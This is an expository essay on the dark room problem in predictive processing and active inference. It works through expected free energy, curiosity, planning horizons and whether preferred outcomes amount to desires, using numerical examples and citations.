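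### The Homeostatic Room

The evidence for the reply is strongest for bodily needs. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone imagine a dark room that meets all of those needs. A drip supplies exactly the right balance of electrolytes, a thermostat keeps the temperature ideal, and similar equipment handles every other bodily function. If our expected states are whatever maintains homeostasis, as some defenders say, this "Homeostatic Room" should be paradise. Yet it seems unlikely that anyone would stay, since prisons also provide food and heating but still need locks.

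Sun and Firestone anticipate the answer that people also make optimistic predictions about which friends they will see and which hikes they will take. An agent with such predictions would leave the Homeostatic Room. In the earlier calculation, the agent that gives "dark" a probability of 0.01 has 6.64 bits of surprise at every dark observation, however well the drip works. So the objection defeats the reply if the agent has expectations only about its body, but not if it also has expectations about its surroundings.

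The two versions are not equally well supported. Physiologists can measure what a body needs, but no comparable measurement shows that a person has a prior for hikes. Evolution is also a less reliable guide to such priors. Sun and Firestone give the example of an ascetic, for whom an optimistic prediction might be a day of solitary meditation instead of a feast with friends. They conclude that calling a prediction optimistic requires consulting the person's desires, which the theory was meant to do without.

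Friston and Clark, two of the reply's original defenders, have since acknowledged its limits. In *Cultivating creativity*, Constant, Friston and Clark (2024) still hold that bodily needs and long-term planning deal with the dark room problem, but they accept that an agent can escape from dark rooms only if it is equipped with the belief that it should. They also describe a remaining difficulty, the "Enlightened Room Problem", of how a predictive agent could look for anything truly different from what it already knows. Their simulated agent crosses a grid of 10,000 cells, and to stop it from staying put, they gave it a strong aversion to the observation it receives in whichever cell it occupies.

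### Predictions that should fulfill themselves

If a confident prediction leads to action that makes it true, unwelcome predictions should come true in the same way. Sun and Firestone imagine someone going out for the evening who predicts, from experience, that they will drink too much. The person brings less cash and asks their friends to keep an eye on them. According to the theory, the prediction ought to make the person drink more, and their friends, who now predict it too, ought to encourage them. Other pessimistic predictions don't seem to be self-fulfilling either. People who expect the stock market to crash don't try to crash it, and people who believe their candidate will lose don't campaign for the other side.

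Van de Cruys and colleagues answered an earlier form of the worry, and their answer covers some of these cases. They argue that precise predictions about the position and movement of one's own body are especially suited to producing action, and that a prediction works as a goal only when the agent is confident of bringing it about. An ordinary investor who predicts a crash is not confident of causing one, so the prediction remains a belief. The same is largely true of someone who predicts an election result, because one person's canvassing is unlikely to change it.

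The drinker is harder to explain. Raising a glass is a bodily movement that the drinker can easily make. A defender might say that "I will drink too much tonight" is too general to specify any movements, whereas handing one's bank card to a friend involves precise ones. But ordering a drink also involves precise movements, and the drinker has made them many times. The theory has to explain why the drinker predicts the movements of handing over the card tonight rather than those of ordering another round, despite expecting to drink too much.

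Sun and Firestone consider two other replies. The first is that people may not really predict what they think they predict, but this would require them to be implausibly ignorant of their own minds, even about forecasts they have just stated. The second is that the real prediction may be "I'll drink too much, or I'll prevent it", but then something has to select between the two outcomes. They add that neither reply clearly works for the crash or the election.

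Fisher and Hohwy allow that an agent can wish for "doom and gloom" and look for observations that make the wish come true. That would fit someone who sabotages themselves, but the drinker predicts a bad outcome without wishing for it. To cover the drinker, the reply needs some difference between the predictions themselves that can replace the everyday distinction between expecting and wanting. The drinker may be very confident of the bad outcome and quite unsure whether the precautions will help, which is a problem for the obvious candidate, precision.

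### Godfrey-Smith's objection and Lundh's answer

In *Living on Earth* (2024), Godfrey-Smith remarks that a dark room would smooth the flow of sensation. The psychologist Lars-Gunnar Lundh answered him in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a 2026 review of the textbook of the same name. Lundh repeats the standard reply and adds that models differ between individuals as well as species, so researchers have to work out case by case what is being minimized. Human models include a preference for light, which evolved over a long time. Lundh concludes that the objection obviously doesn't affect the free-energy principle.

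The answer rebuts half of what Godfrey-Smith wrote. Smoothing the flow of sensation means lowering its entropy, and an agent can do that while its surprise goes up. But Godfrey-Smith concluded that perception and action are not just for reducing surprise, and Lundh comes close to agreeing. The human model in Lundh's answer contains preferences as well as predictions, and the preference for light is much of the reason people leave the room. Lundh also questions the textbook's practice of redescribing the states an organism values as states it believes to be likely. Lundh writes that prescriptions can't be reduced to descriptions, and doubts that bacteria have beliefs of this kind.

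Lundh also quotes Friston's remark in a 2018 interview that the first thing we would do on entering a dark room is turn on the lights, because this resolves uncertainty. This reason to act doesn't depend on an evolved dislike of the dark. Even a cave animal might want to know what else is in the cave. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues base their reply to Sun and Firestone on this kind of reason, which they say arises once an agent minimizes free energy over a sequence of future observations instead of one moment at a time.

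## The reply from long-run surprise and information seeking

Leaving a dark room usually raises an agent's prediction error for a while. Seth and colleagues answer that the agent also learns how its world works, and can use that knowledge to bring later sensations closer to its expectations. On this view, an agent must be curious now to keep its surprise low over the long term.

This argument depends partly on the reply about evolved expectations. In a perfectly predictable room, surprise is already close to zero, so exploring reduces total surprise only if staying would become surprising later. Suppose the food in the room will last five days, each hungry day after that brings 10 bits of surprise, and finding a shop brings 4 bits from unfamiliar sights. An agent that minimizes its total surprise over ten days will go out, because the trip adds 4 bits and prevents 50. But hunger is this surprising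 only to an agent that optimistically predicts it will be fed.

Seth and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that such agents are "intrinsically drawn towards novel experiences". This claim depends on the agent minimizing expected free energy when it plans, a different quantity that includes a reward for gaining information.

### Two forms of expected free energy

An agent can't compute the free energy of an observation it hasn't received, so it scores a plan by averaging over the observations it predicts. For a single future step, let q(o) be the agent's prediction of what it will observe under the plan, q(h) its prediction of the hidden causes, and C(o) its preferred outcomes, written as probabilities. Lower scores are better. One form of the score is:

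G = risk + ambiguity

risk = Σ q(o) log [ q(o) / C(o) ]

ambiguity = Σ q(h) × entropy of p(o | h)

Risk, the divergence introduced earlier, is zero when the agent expects each outcome to occur exactly as often as it prefers. Ambiguity measures how unpredictable the observation would be even if the agent knew its cause. It is high in fog, where the same tree can look like many things.

The other form is:

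G = −Σ q(o) log C(o) − expected information gain

expected information gain = Σ q(o) × divergence of q(h | o) from q(h)

The sum containing C(o) is the surprise the agent expects, measured against its preferences instead of its forecasts. Information gain is how much the agent expects the observation to change its beliefs about hidden causes. Because of the minus sign, a plan scores better the more the agent expects to learn from it.

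In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) prove that these two forms are equal. The key step is that expected information gain equals the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity, which leaves the part of the unpredictability that comes from not knowing the cause. For a longer plan, the agent adds up the scores of the steps. Some versions also have a "novelty" term, which rewards learning about lasting features of the model, such as how reliable a sensor is.

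*On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) illustrates the ambiguity term with someone turning on the light in a dark room. The example fits a dim room better than a dark one. In complete darkness, every arrangement of the furniture produces the observation "dark", so the ambiguity is zero, and the reason to turn on the light is information gain.

### What curiosity does without preferences

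Suppose an agent has uniform preferences, with a probability of 0.2 on each of five outcomes: "dark", a bus, a cyclist, a dog and a busker. Relative to these preferences, every observation carries the same surprise, log₂ 5 or about 2.32 bits, so only information gain can make one plan better than another. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) also uses a uniform preference distribution, which makes the preference term constant, to build a program driven only by curiosity.

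We can compare the room with two streets. In the noisy street, the four sights appear at random, and the agent learns nothing else from seeing them. In the other street, the same sight always appears. The agent doesn't know which of the four it is and thinks them equally likely, but it would find out by looking once.

| Place | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected surprise relative to preferences | Information gain | Score |
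|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 2.32 | 0 | 2.32 | 0 | 2.32 bits |
| Noisy street | 0.32 | 2 | 2.32 | 0 | 2.32 bits |
| Street with an unknown fixed sight | 0.32 | 0 | 2.32 | 2 | 0.32 bits |
| The same street, once the sight is known | 2.32 | 0 | 2.32 | 0 | 2.32 bits |

The agent leaves the room for the street where it can learn something, but after one look the street scores no better than the room. From then on the agent has no reason to prefer one place to another, so curiosity explains why it leaves the room but not where it settles.

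Even a mild preference for darkness will bring the agent back to the room. Suppose it assigns a preferred probability of 0.3 to "dark" and 0.175 to each street sight. The room scores 1.74 bits. The first look at the unknown sight scores 0.51 bits, so the agent goes out, but each later look scores 2.51 bits, so it returns to the room and stays there. If it prefers "dark" more than four times as strongly as each street sight, the 2 bits of information from the first look won't be enough to make it leave at all.

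The agent with these probabilities went out into a street of random sights when it chose by risk alone. The full score reverses that choice, because the street's ambiguity adds 2 bits, bringing its total to 2.51 bits.

How long curiosity lasts depends on the model. Suppose the sight in the street keeps changing at random, and the agent's model treats whatever is currently there as a hidden state. Each look gives the agent 2 bits of information about that state, so with flat preferences the street's score stays at 0.32 bits indefinitely. An agent whose model has no such hidden state would treat the same street as noise and score it at 2.32 bits. Thornton's question about where the model comes from therefore applies to curiosity as well as to surprise.

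Preferences can also work against exploration. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an agent that prefers transitions its model already predicts with confidence. Minimizing expected free energy in the usual way would lead it into the dark room problem, so a scaling parameter makes it seek informative actions instead.

### Whether curiosity follows from the principle

The usual argument for expected free energy starts from the premise that everything about the agent must change so as to minimize free energy. The agent's only consistent expectation is then that its plans will minimize free energy in the future. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, accept that this argument needs some measure of future free energy, but deny that expected free energy is the only candidate or the most natural one.

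"Whence the Expected Free Energy?" constructs an alternative that keeps two properties of variational free energy. This alternative, called the "free energy of the future", compares the model with the belief the agent would hold after an observation, and it is never smaller than the expected surprise. Expected free energy equals this quantity minus the expected information gain, so it rewards curiosity "by construction".

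In the example, the new quantity gives the agent no reason to explore, although the scores and the agent's choice depend on how the designer encodes the preferences. Suppose the designer sets the overall probability of each outcome to 0.2 and leaves the agent's beliefs about what each outcome would reveal unchanged. All four cases then score 2.32 bits, and the agent is indifferent. If the designer instead gives each outcome a probability of 0.2 whatever its hidden cause, the information gain counts as a penalty. The street with the unknown sight then scores 4.32 bits, and the agent stays in the room. Millidge and colleagues are referring to this kind of penalty when they describe an agent that pursues its preferences while exploring as little as possible.

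Free energy is useful because it puts an upper limit on surprise, but expected free energy is usually smaller than the expected surprise and so doesn't limit it. The unknown street has an expected free energy of 0.32 bits, although its expected surprise relative to preferences is 2.32 bits. A plan can therefore lower its expected free energy by being more informative without making the agent's observations any less surprising.

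This is hard to reconcile with the letter Seth wrote with Millidge, Buckley and Tschantz, which cites the latter three's paper. In the letter, they write that the information terms "arise naturally out of the mathematical formalism" and are not ad hoc additions. That is true for anyone who starts from expected free energy, because the information term then follows by algebra, as Millidge, Buckley and Tschantz also acknowledge in their paper. But Seth and colleagues need to justify starting there, since they claim that agents who minimize free energy over the long term must minimize expected free energy.

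The two texts also differ on whether the resulting exploration is optimal. In the letter, Seth and colleagues describe the information terms as a Bayes-optimal way to trade short-term free energy against long-term free energy. In the paper, Millidge and colleagues think that deriving optimal exploration would probably require a model of several connected time steps and of learning itself. The letter is still partly compatible with the paper's conclusion, because Seth and colleagues suggest that experiments could show which of several free-energy quantities best describes agents leaving dark rooms. There would be little need for such experiments if the principle already determined which quantity that was.

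Millidge and colleagues propose a third score, the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the future it desires. They argue that this score has a clearer rationale and that it becomes ordinary variational free energy once an observation has arrived. The agent can then use one objective for perceiving and planning. In the flat-preference example, the score equals the risk column of the table. The noisy street scores 0.32 bits every time, so the agent would leave the room permanently but might spend the rest of its life watching noise. Millidge and colleagues leave open which score, if any, the free-energy principle requires, and note that the answer may differ in continuous time.

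Da Costa, Parr and colleagues make the opposing case from physics. In *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (2020), they start from the systems the free-energy principle describes, which persist over time, and say that the most likely actions of these systems can be shown to minimize expected free energy. On this account, curiosity follows from persistence and doesn't have to be designed in. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) gives a later version that uses probabilities over whole paths and also arrives at expected value plus expected information gain. Millidge and colleagues reply that this type of argument recasts the problem in terms of another quantity, the Gibbs free energy, which then needs its own justification.

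Champion and colleagues found a different gap. They looked for a single definition from which all the published forms of expected free energy follow. One candidate, risk over observations plus ambiguity, yields the information-gain form exactly and two other forms as upper bounds, but nobody had yet justified it as a starting point. It also restricts what an agent can prefer. Suppose a sensor distinguishes dark from light correctly 60% of the time. Even in permanent darkness it will report "dark" in only 60% of readings, so a preference for "dark" in 80% of readings is incompatible with the agent's own account of its sensor. (To satisfy the equations, darkness would need a probability of 2 and light a probability of −1.)

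Another candidate does have a known justification, but it yields only two of the forms, not the information-gain form. Its risk term compares hidden states with preferred states, which makes a difference in the example. There are eight combinations of the agent's location and the unknown sight. If the agent prefers all eight equally, staying in the room and looking at the street both score 1 bit. Either way, the agent predicts four equally likely combinations, and finding out which one is real doesn't improve the score, so a one-step planner using it would have no reason to look.

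Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, show that an agent can minimize ordinary variational free energy and still plan by expected free energy, with an extra term that penalizes changing its beliefs. To get this result, they build curiosity into the agent's model by adding three "epistemic priors". The first favors plans that keep many future states possible, the second favors states that produce predictable observations, and the third favors observations that would teach the agent about lasting features of its world. They describe these priors as necessary and sufficient for the information-gathering behavior.

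This answers the complaint that active inference needs one objective for perceiving and another for planning. It doesn't show that the principle requires curiosity, because the behavior comes from the added priors. If a designer reversed the prior that favors instructive observations, the same minimization would steer the agent away from them. Unusually, these priors also depend on beliefs the agent is still computing. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the method under the motto "keep the objective and change the model". The method also needs a separate correction, because variational free energy would otherwise reward the agent for keeping its actions unpredictable.

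The literature hasn't settled on one description of expected free energy. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) defines it as the variational free energy an agent expects to incur, a definition that Millidge and colleagues reject. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) attributes planning to "placing priors over paths to minimise expected free energy". The second description fits the evidence better, since every derivation that recovers the curiosity term relies on something beyond the instruction to avoid surprise.

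### How far ahead the agent looks

Sun and Firestone object that Seth and colleagues never specify the period over which minds minimize expected free energy. It might be a day, a lifetime or the history of the species, and phrases such as "long temporal horizons" could fit almost any behavior. In the example of the room with five days of food, an agent that looks three days ahead has no reason to find a shop, while one that looks six days ahead accepts 4 bits of surprise to avoid 10. An observer who chose the horizon after seeing what the agent did could explain either result.

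In a computer program, the horizon is a number the designer picks. The objection therefore has more force against the theory as an account of minds than against any particular program. To answer it, researchers would have to estimate a person's or an animal's horizon in one task and use that estimate to predict behavior in another.

Looking further ahead also requires plans that can depend on what the agent observes along the way. Standard programs compare fixed sequences of actions, which can include "read the sign, then turn left" but not "read the sign, then turn whichever way it points". *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) reviews a result that Lancelot Da Costa and others published in 2023. When preferences become so sharp that only the best outcomes count, standard expected free energy gives optimal choices one step ahead, but not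 in general over longer periods. A recursive version, in which the agent works out what it would believe and do after each possible observation, is optimal over any finite period. This weakens the suggestion that the information term by itself correctly balances the present against the future.

Sun and Firestone also describe a terminally ill patient who finally takes a long-planned trip. The trip can hardly be meant to improve the patient's later predictions, because the patient won't live to use them. The formula for expected free energy explains this case better than the argument for the formula does, because the information reward doesn't depend on any later use. In the example, the unknown street scores 0.32 bits even if it is the last thing the agent will ever see. But a defender who explains the trip this way treats learning as an end in itself, and can no longer say that people are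 curious because curiosity lowers their surprise in the long run.

Someone replaying a favorite song presents the opposite difficulty, since they may have plenty of time left but almost nothing to learn. The score can still favor the song if it is a preferred outcome, but then the preference explains the behavior and curiosity contributes nothing. One can partly reply that people forget details and notice new ones, but this seems a weak reason to replay a song they know by heart.

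Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain roller coasters and poetry in detail. They don't count this as a failure, because they regard the free-energy principle as a framework for producing testable hypotheses, not a hypothesis itself. Sun and Firestone reply that one can still ask which mental phenomena the framework helps to explain. The successes Seth and colleagues cite include models of eye movements and of how bacteria follow chemicals, but the dispute is about neither.

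### Novelty and creativity

In *A nice surprise?*, Clark divides the dark room problem into three traps. The "Death Trap" is the familiar one, in which the agent stays somewhere predictable and starves. In the "Boredom Trap", it stays alive but seeks out only the sensations it expects. The "Merely Modest Exploration Trap" applies to theories that explain exploration by its usefulness, since people seem to value novelty and play well beyond any practical benefit. Clark thinks that to escape all three, a theory must combine the minimization of long-term prediction error with what evolution has built into a species, the search for information, and cultural practices.

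In the comments on *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind*, Clark gives examples of what these additions might be. Evolution and learning could install a policy that lowers the value of a state the longer the agent occupies it. Other policies might value a state by how many new ones it opens up. Art, literature and science then train people to expect increasingly refined kinds of novelty. Each suggestion would get an agent out of the dark room, but a built-in liking for change explains novelty seeking only if there is separate evidence for that liking.

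Clark cites an experiment in which Celeste Kidd and colleagues showed seven- and eight-month-olds sequences of events and measured when they looked away. The infants were most likely to look away when an event's negative log probability, which is surprise in the technical sense, was very low or very high. Their attention therefore did not favor the least surprising events. The result fits information seeking if infants have nothing left to learn from highly predictable events and find highly improbable ones too hard to learn from. But the experiment, as Clark describes it, measured attention and not how much the infants learned.

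*Surfing uncertainty with screams* applies predictive processing to horror films and extends the idea to thrill-seeking. It describes people as seeking uncertainty and enjoying its resolution, which is a reasonable account of someone watching a new horror film. On this account, the pleasure of resolving uncertainty is part of the motive, and a dark room with nothing left to resolve would not provide that pleasure.

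Creativity again raises the "Enlightened Room Problem" of how a predictive agent could seek anything truly new. Constant and colleagues suggest that a changing environment can push an agent to try behavior that its own model wouldn't have led it to. They tested this on agents that started at the center of a grid, could sense only the neighboring cells, and planned one step ahead. The agents had 100 trials to reach the edge and collect as many of 250 scattered rewards as they could.

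Constant and colleagues ran 100 agents in each of four conditions. In some, they periodically loosened the agents' beliefs about where their movements would lead. In others, they moved the rewards on every trial. They measured novelty by the entropy of an agent's movements, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Condition | Mean rewards | Mean trials to reach the edge | Movement entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
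| Fixed beliefs, fixed rewards | 2.98 | 50.0 | 0.05% |
| Changing beliefs, fixed rewards | 2.88 | 75.8 | 50.2% |
| Fixed beliefs, moving rewards | 2.43 | 62.7 | 33.8% |
| Changing beliefs, moving rewards | 2.18 | 58.0 | 66.6% |

Nearly every undisturbed agent went straight to the edge in a single direction. The disturbances made the agents' routes much more varied, but on average the agents took longer and collected fewer rewards. Constant and colleagues count a product as creative only if it is both novel and suited to the task, and they acknowledge that many agents failed by that standard. The best was agent 47, in the condition with fixed beliefs and moving rewards. It reached the edge in 50 trials and collected three rewards, about as well as the undisturbed agents did, and its movement entropy was 19.6%.

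The results support the modest claim that an agent with a limited model can behave in new ways when something disturbs it. They are weaker evidence about creativity, since random wandering can also produce high movement entropy. The disturbances also came from the experimenters, who loosened the beliefs and moved the rewards. Constant and colleagues suggest that people create such disturbances for themselves by building worlds full of experiments, art and incentives, which keep giving their brains something new to explain.

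For that suggestion to work, an agent that minimizes free energy must have a reason to make its surroundings less settled. Bruineberg and colleagues studied agents that reshape their environments and describe the opposite tendency. People who cut across a park gradually wear a path, which encourages others to do the same. The walkers and the park come to fit each other, and the route becomes more predictable.

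## The view that preferred outcomes are desires under another name

Both replies get an agent out of the dark room by giving it more than the aim of avoiding surprise. One adds optimistic predictions, and the other adds a reward for information but still relies on preferred outcomes. Critics say these additions are desires, and that an animal leaves the room for the ordinary reason that it wants something elsewhere.

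The charge is damaging mainly because the theory was supposed to do without desires. Van de Cruys and colleagues write that goals and desires don't differ essentially from beliefs and predictions, and they criticize traditional psychology for relying on "an elusive and degenerate duality" of the two.

### What makes a prediction optimistic

Sun and Firestone base this charge on their point about the ascetic, that a prediction is optimistic only relative to what a person wants. The theory allows only the desire to minimize surprise, which the ascetic would share with everyone else. They conclude that the theory gets people out of dark rooms by "smuggling in desires after all".

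A defender could give up the word "optimistic" and list the predictions that happen to be very precise in a given person, without claiming that they are good for the person or that the person wants them to come true. But another of Sun and Firestone's objections would still apply. The list would contain the same desires we already knew the person had, so it is unclear what the theory adds. They point out that Skinner at least had a principled reason for redescribing behavior as reinforcement, since he thought talk of inner mental states was unscientific. Defenders of predictive processing can't give that reason, because their theory is about inner states.

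Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that everyday explanations are no better. Saying that people do charitable things because they want to act charitably tells us little. They argue that predictive processing can go further because it offers a Bayesian account of how people learn their goals, often by observing their own past actions and inferring what they value. They also claim that once a theorist has specified an organism's body, its niche and its initial expectations, everything else must follow from the attempt to minimize long-term prediction error, including how the organism will resolve apparent conflicts between belief and desire.

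If anyone could do that for a whole person, it would be an advantage over ordinary talk of wanting. However, the initial expectations are about the kinds of state the organism "should inhabit", and a critic can reply that these expectations already contain the desires.

### Two versions of predictive processing

Junker and colleagues think that both sides have overlooked a split within the theory. They start from the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, which holds that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Action also requires a desire, and a desire isn't a special kind of belief. "Desire" here includes urges, approval, liking and the judgment that an action is one's duty, so explaining charity by moral conviction can still be Humean.

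"Optimistic" predictive processing, as Junker and colleagues call it, is anti-Humean because it has only one kind of mental state, the precision-weighted prediction. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm and keeps predicting them when they fail to arrive. Reflexes then contract the muscles until the sensations match the prediction.

Junker and colleagues trace the other version, "preference" predictive processing, to a 2015 paper by Friston and five co-authors that introduced expected free energy. They compare an agent that scores its plans by expected free energy to a chess player who picks a move because its likely consequences are close to those she would like. She needs an idea of what will happen and an idea of what she would like to happen, and the two can differ.

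Standard programs of this type store the agent's account of how its world works separately from its preferred outcomes. The account is in matrices A and B. Matrix A contains the probability of each observation in each hidden state of the world, such as the probability of seeing "dark" when the lights are off. Matrix B contains the probability that one state will follow another under each action, such as the probability of ending up in the street after opening the door. The preferred outcomes are in matrix C, written C(o) in the formulas for expected free energy.

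Junker and colleagues illustrate the separation with an agent that prefers to see red and explores a world in which everything is blue. For example, if the agent starts with one imaginary observation of each color and then sees blue 98 times, it gives the next sight a 99% chance of being blue. Its C matrix still gives red 0.9 and blue 0.1. Another blue sight therefore carries 0.01 bits of surprise relative to the agent's forecast and 3.32 bits relative to its preferences.

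C is hard to read as a belief, such as "a creature like me sees red", because it would then contradict the agent's other forecast. Nobody can consistently give the next sight a 99% chance of being blue and a 90% chance of being red. Reading C as a forecast about the long run doesn't remove the contradiction, since the agent has learned that its whole world is blue. If C is a wish, there is no conflict, because the agent can expect to see blue and still prefer to see red.

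Junker and colleagues call C a desire because the agent uses it as the standard for choosing plans and doesn't revise it when it revises its beliefs about the world. Keeping C in a separate matrix wouldn't be enough to make it a desire, because if the agent updated C from the same observations as A, it would come to prefer blue. Some programs that learn their preferences behave much like this.

An optimistic agent would be worse off in the blue world. To keep looking for red, it has to keep predicting red, which means misjudging its surroundings. This may be tolerable when the false prediction is about blood sugar, but it seriously handicaps an agent that needs an accurate map to find what it is looking for.

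### Precision, cake and Buridan's donkey

In optimistic predictive processing, precision determines which prediction prevails. Junker and colleagues suspect that this account relies on desire without acknowledging it. If a person can raise or lower a prediction's precision at will, then the theory explains her choices by appealing to an agent inside her who already makes choices.

They think the preference version explains dieting better. In the optimistic version, a dieter has to predict stubbornly that she won't eat the cake. In the preference version, she can recognize that the cake would satisfy one of her preferences and still keep to her diet, because the plan to diet has become more precise than the plan to eat cake. This is more believable, but it doesn't explain what makes the diet the more precise plan. The optimistic version leaves the same question open about predictions, so an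 answer would help both versions.

Their other example is Buridan's donkey, which stands between two equally attractive bales of hay and must choose one or starve. They argue that an optimistic agent can't break the tie if its predictions about the two bales are equally precise. But an agent with beliefs and desires can't break it either if it expects the same from both bales and wants them equally. Some philosophers think the agent can break the tie by arbitrarily forming an intention, which is neither a belief nor a desire. So the donkey is as much a problem for a simple Humean theory as for a theory built only on predictions.

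The argument from the blue world is stronger, and it leads to a choice for defenders of predictive processing. The theory attracts people because it is parsimonious, with one kind of state and one process, and because it promises to explain everything about the mind. Junker and colleagues argue that it can't do both. The optimistic version is parsimonious but has trouble explaining how people change their goals while keeping their beliefs, as in the dilemma about revision. The preference version can explain more, but it adds a separate store of preferred outcomes, like the rewards in reinforcement learning or the values in Bayesian decision theory.

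### Turning rewards into preferences and back

The resemblance to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act so as to collect as much reward as possible, is close enough to write down. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, describe the concept of utility as an apparent bone of contention between active inference and a rival approach, in which agents maximize utility under limits on information. Yet it takes only one line to turn a reward function r(o) into a distribution of preferred outcomes:

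C(o) = exp(r(o)) / Σ exp(r(o′))

The sum runs over all possible outcomes and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To go back, take the logarithm:

r(o) = log C(o)

Suppose an agent can end up in the dark, in the street or in front of a meal, and these outcomes have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 respectively. Powers of 2 can replace exp if the logarithms are in base 2.

| Outcome | Reward | 2 to the power of the reward | Preferred probability | Log₂ of that probability |
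|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 0 | 1 | 1/7 | −2.81 |
| Street | 1 | 2 | 2/7 | −1.81 |
| Meal | 2 | 4 | 4/7 | −0.81 |

Each number in the last column is the original reward minus 2.81. Subtracting the same amount from every reward does not change which plan has the highest expected reward, so an agent that maximizes expected reward will make the same choices with either column. Reversing the sign of the last column gives the surprise of each outcome relative to the agent's preferences, so minimizing the expected value of this surprise is the same as maximizing expected reward.

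The translation also works on the evolved expectations that were supposed to replace desires. One agent in the earlier example gave "dark" a prior of 0.01 and each street sight a prior of 0.2475, and it left the room because darkness surprised it. Someone could also describe this agent as receiving 4.63 more units of reward for a street sight than for darkness, and no one could tell from its choices between the room and the street which description was right.

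Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, including Friston, use the same translation in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020). They state that log priors can be interpreted as reward functions and vice versa, and that an active inference agent's behavior depends completely on its preferences. They still see a profound philosophical difference, because reinforcement learning starts from the aim of maximizing reward, while active inference describes systems that keep themselves intact over time.

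The translation works in both directions, so it doesn't by itself show that preferred outcomes are desires. A defender can equally say that rewards are prior beliefs. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, illustrates this symmetry with the complete class theorem from statistics. On one reading of the theorem, for any reward function and any set of choices, there are some prior beliefs that make those choices optimal. We therefore can't tell from an agent's choices whether it acts on a desire or on a prior. The blue world matters more than the algebra because it tests what happens to C when the evidence changes, which is where beliefs and desires differ.

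### What the translation leaves over

Translating preferred outcomes into desires doesn't change the information gain term in an active inference agent's score. Apart from a constant, minimizing expected free energy means maximizing expected reward plus expected information gain.

Suppose the agent with the three outcomes must choose between a plan that certainly leads to the meal and one that leads to the meal or the street with equal probability. Seeing where the second plan leads would teach it one bit about its surroundings. The first plan has an expected reward of 2. The second has an expected reward of 1.5 plus 1 bit of information, for a total of 2.5. The agent chooses the second plan, although a reward maximizer would choose the first.

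Da Costa and colleagues include a number β that controls how sharply the agent prefers rewarding states. They multiply each reward by β before turning it into a probability. In the example, this decides what the agent does:

| β | Preferred probability of dark, street, meal | Score of the certain meal | Score of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14, 0.29, 0.57 | 0.81 bits | 0.31 bits | Gamble |
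| 2 | 0.05, 0.19, 0.76 | 0.39 bits | 0.39 bits | Either |
| 3 | 0.01, 0.11, 0.88 | 0.19 bits | 0.69 bits | Meal |

Multiplying every reward by three doesn't change a reward maximizer's choice, because the ranking of the plans stays the same, but it reverses the active inference agent's choice. The C matrix therefore sets both the agent's order of preference and how much reward it will give up to gain one bit of information.

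If the agent can observe the state of the world directly, the leftover term is the entropy of the states it predicts, which Da Costa and colleagues describe as keeping options open. With β at 1, an agent free to set the probabilities of the three outcomes would choose 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. It would therefore accept a one-in-seven chance of ending up in the dark, whereas a reward maximizer would choose the meal.

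Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in the limit as β goes to infinity, every plan that minimizes expected free energy also maximizes expected reward. If several plans tie for the highest expected reward, the agent picks one that keeps its future states as varied as possible and its observations informative about them. The proof assumes that the agent knows how its world works and draws the correct conclusions from its observations.

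A theory of desire can explain information seeking without a separate information term, because a reward maximizer has a reason to seek information it can use. Suppose a meal worth 2 is behind one of two doors, there is only darkness behind the other, and reading a sign that identifies the right door reduces the total reward by 0.2. Guessing is worth 1 on average, while reading the sign first is worth 1.8. An agent that plans as if it will never learn from later observations expects only 0.8 from reading the sign first, because it assumes that it will still have to guess. A bonus for information can make this agent read the sign.

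Wei uses this idea to relate the two approaches and derives two upper limits on how far a planner can fall short of the best possible reward maximizer. For the naive planner, the limit grows with the square of the planning horizon. Adding the information bonus subtracts a term that grows in proportion to the horizon. The proof needs demanding assumptions, including that every relevant step brings a good deal of information and that the preferences are strong enough to keep the agent from collecting information for its own sake. A smaller upper limit also doesn't guarantee that the agent with the bonus will do better in a particular task.

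A recursive planner already accounts for what it will learn and how it will use that information. Wei points out that adding the bonus to such a planner moves it away from the best reward-maximizing policy, and that it may then collect too much information and do its task less well. The bonus therefore doesn't answer the charge, because it either compensates for shortsighted planning, which helps the agent get what it already prefers, or goes further and makes the agent value information for its own sake, which most people would call wanting to know.

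Defenders can still point to evidence that the combined score describes people better than reward alone. Da Costa and colleagues cite studies in which people explore and keep their options open, and they suggest comparing models on such data. If the combined score fits best, that will be a reason to include curiosity in a theory of choice. But a model with rewards and a suitable information bonus would fit equally well, so the result wouldn't justify calling the rest of the score a belief.

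### Those who deny the charge and those who accept it

The firmest denial is in the textbook *Active Inference* (2022) by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston. In a passage that Junker and colleagues quote, Parr and his coauthors explain that using expected free energy gives an agent an implicit prior belief that it will realize its preferences. Its preference for a course of action then becomes a belief about what it will do, which "replaces the notion of value with the notion of (prior) belief". They admit this looks strange to anyone used to keeping value and belief apart.

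The passage may turn a preference for a course of action into a belief, but the belief is that the agent will realize its preferences about outcomes, so those preferences are still part of the explanation. Junker and colleagues add that "belief" in this literature means any probability distribution, which leaves open whether the agent changes the distribution to match the world or changes the world to match the distribution.

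In an earlier synthesis of active inference for discrete states, Da Costa and colleagues describe a preference as "something an agent (believes it) is likely to work towards". The two readings are easy to confuse here, because a preference is a belief about the agent's own behavior only if the words in parentheses are included. Without them, it is a disposition to pursue something, which is how many philosophers define a desire.

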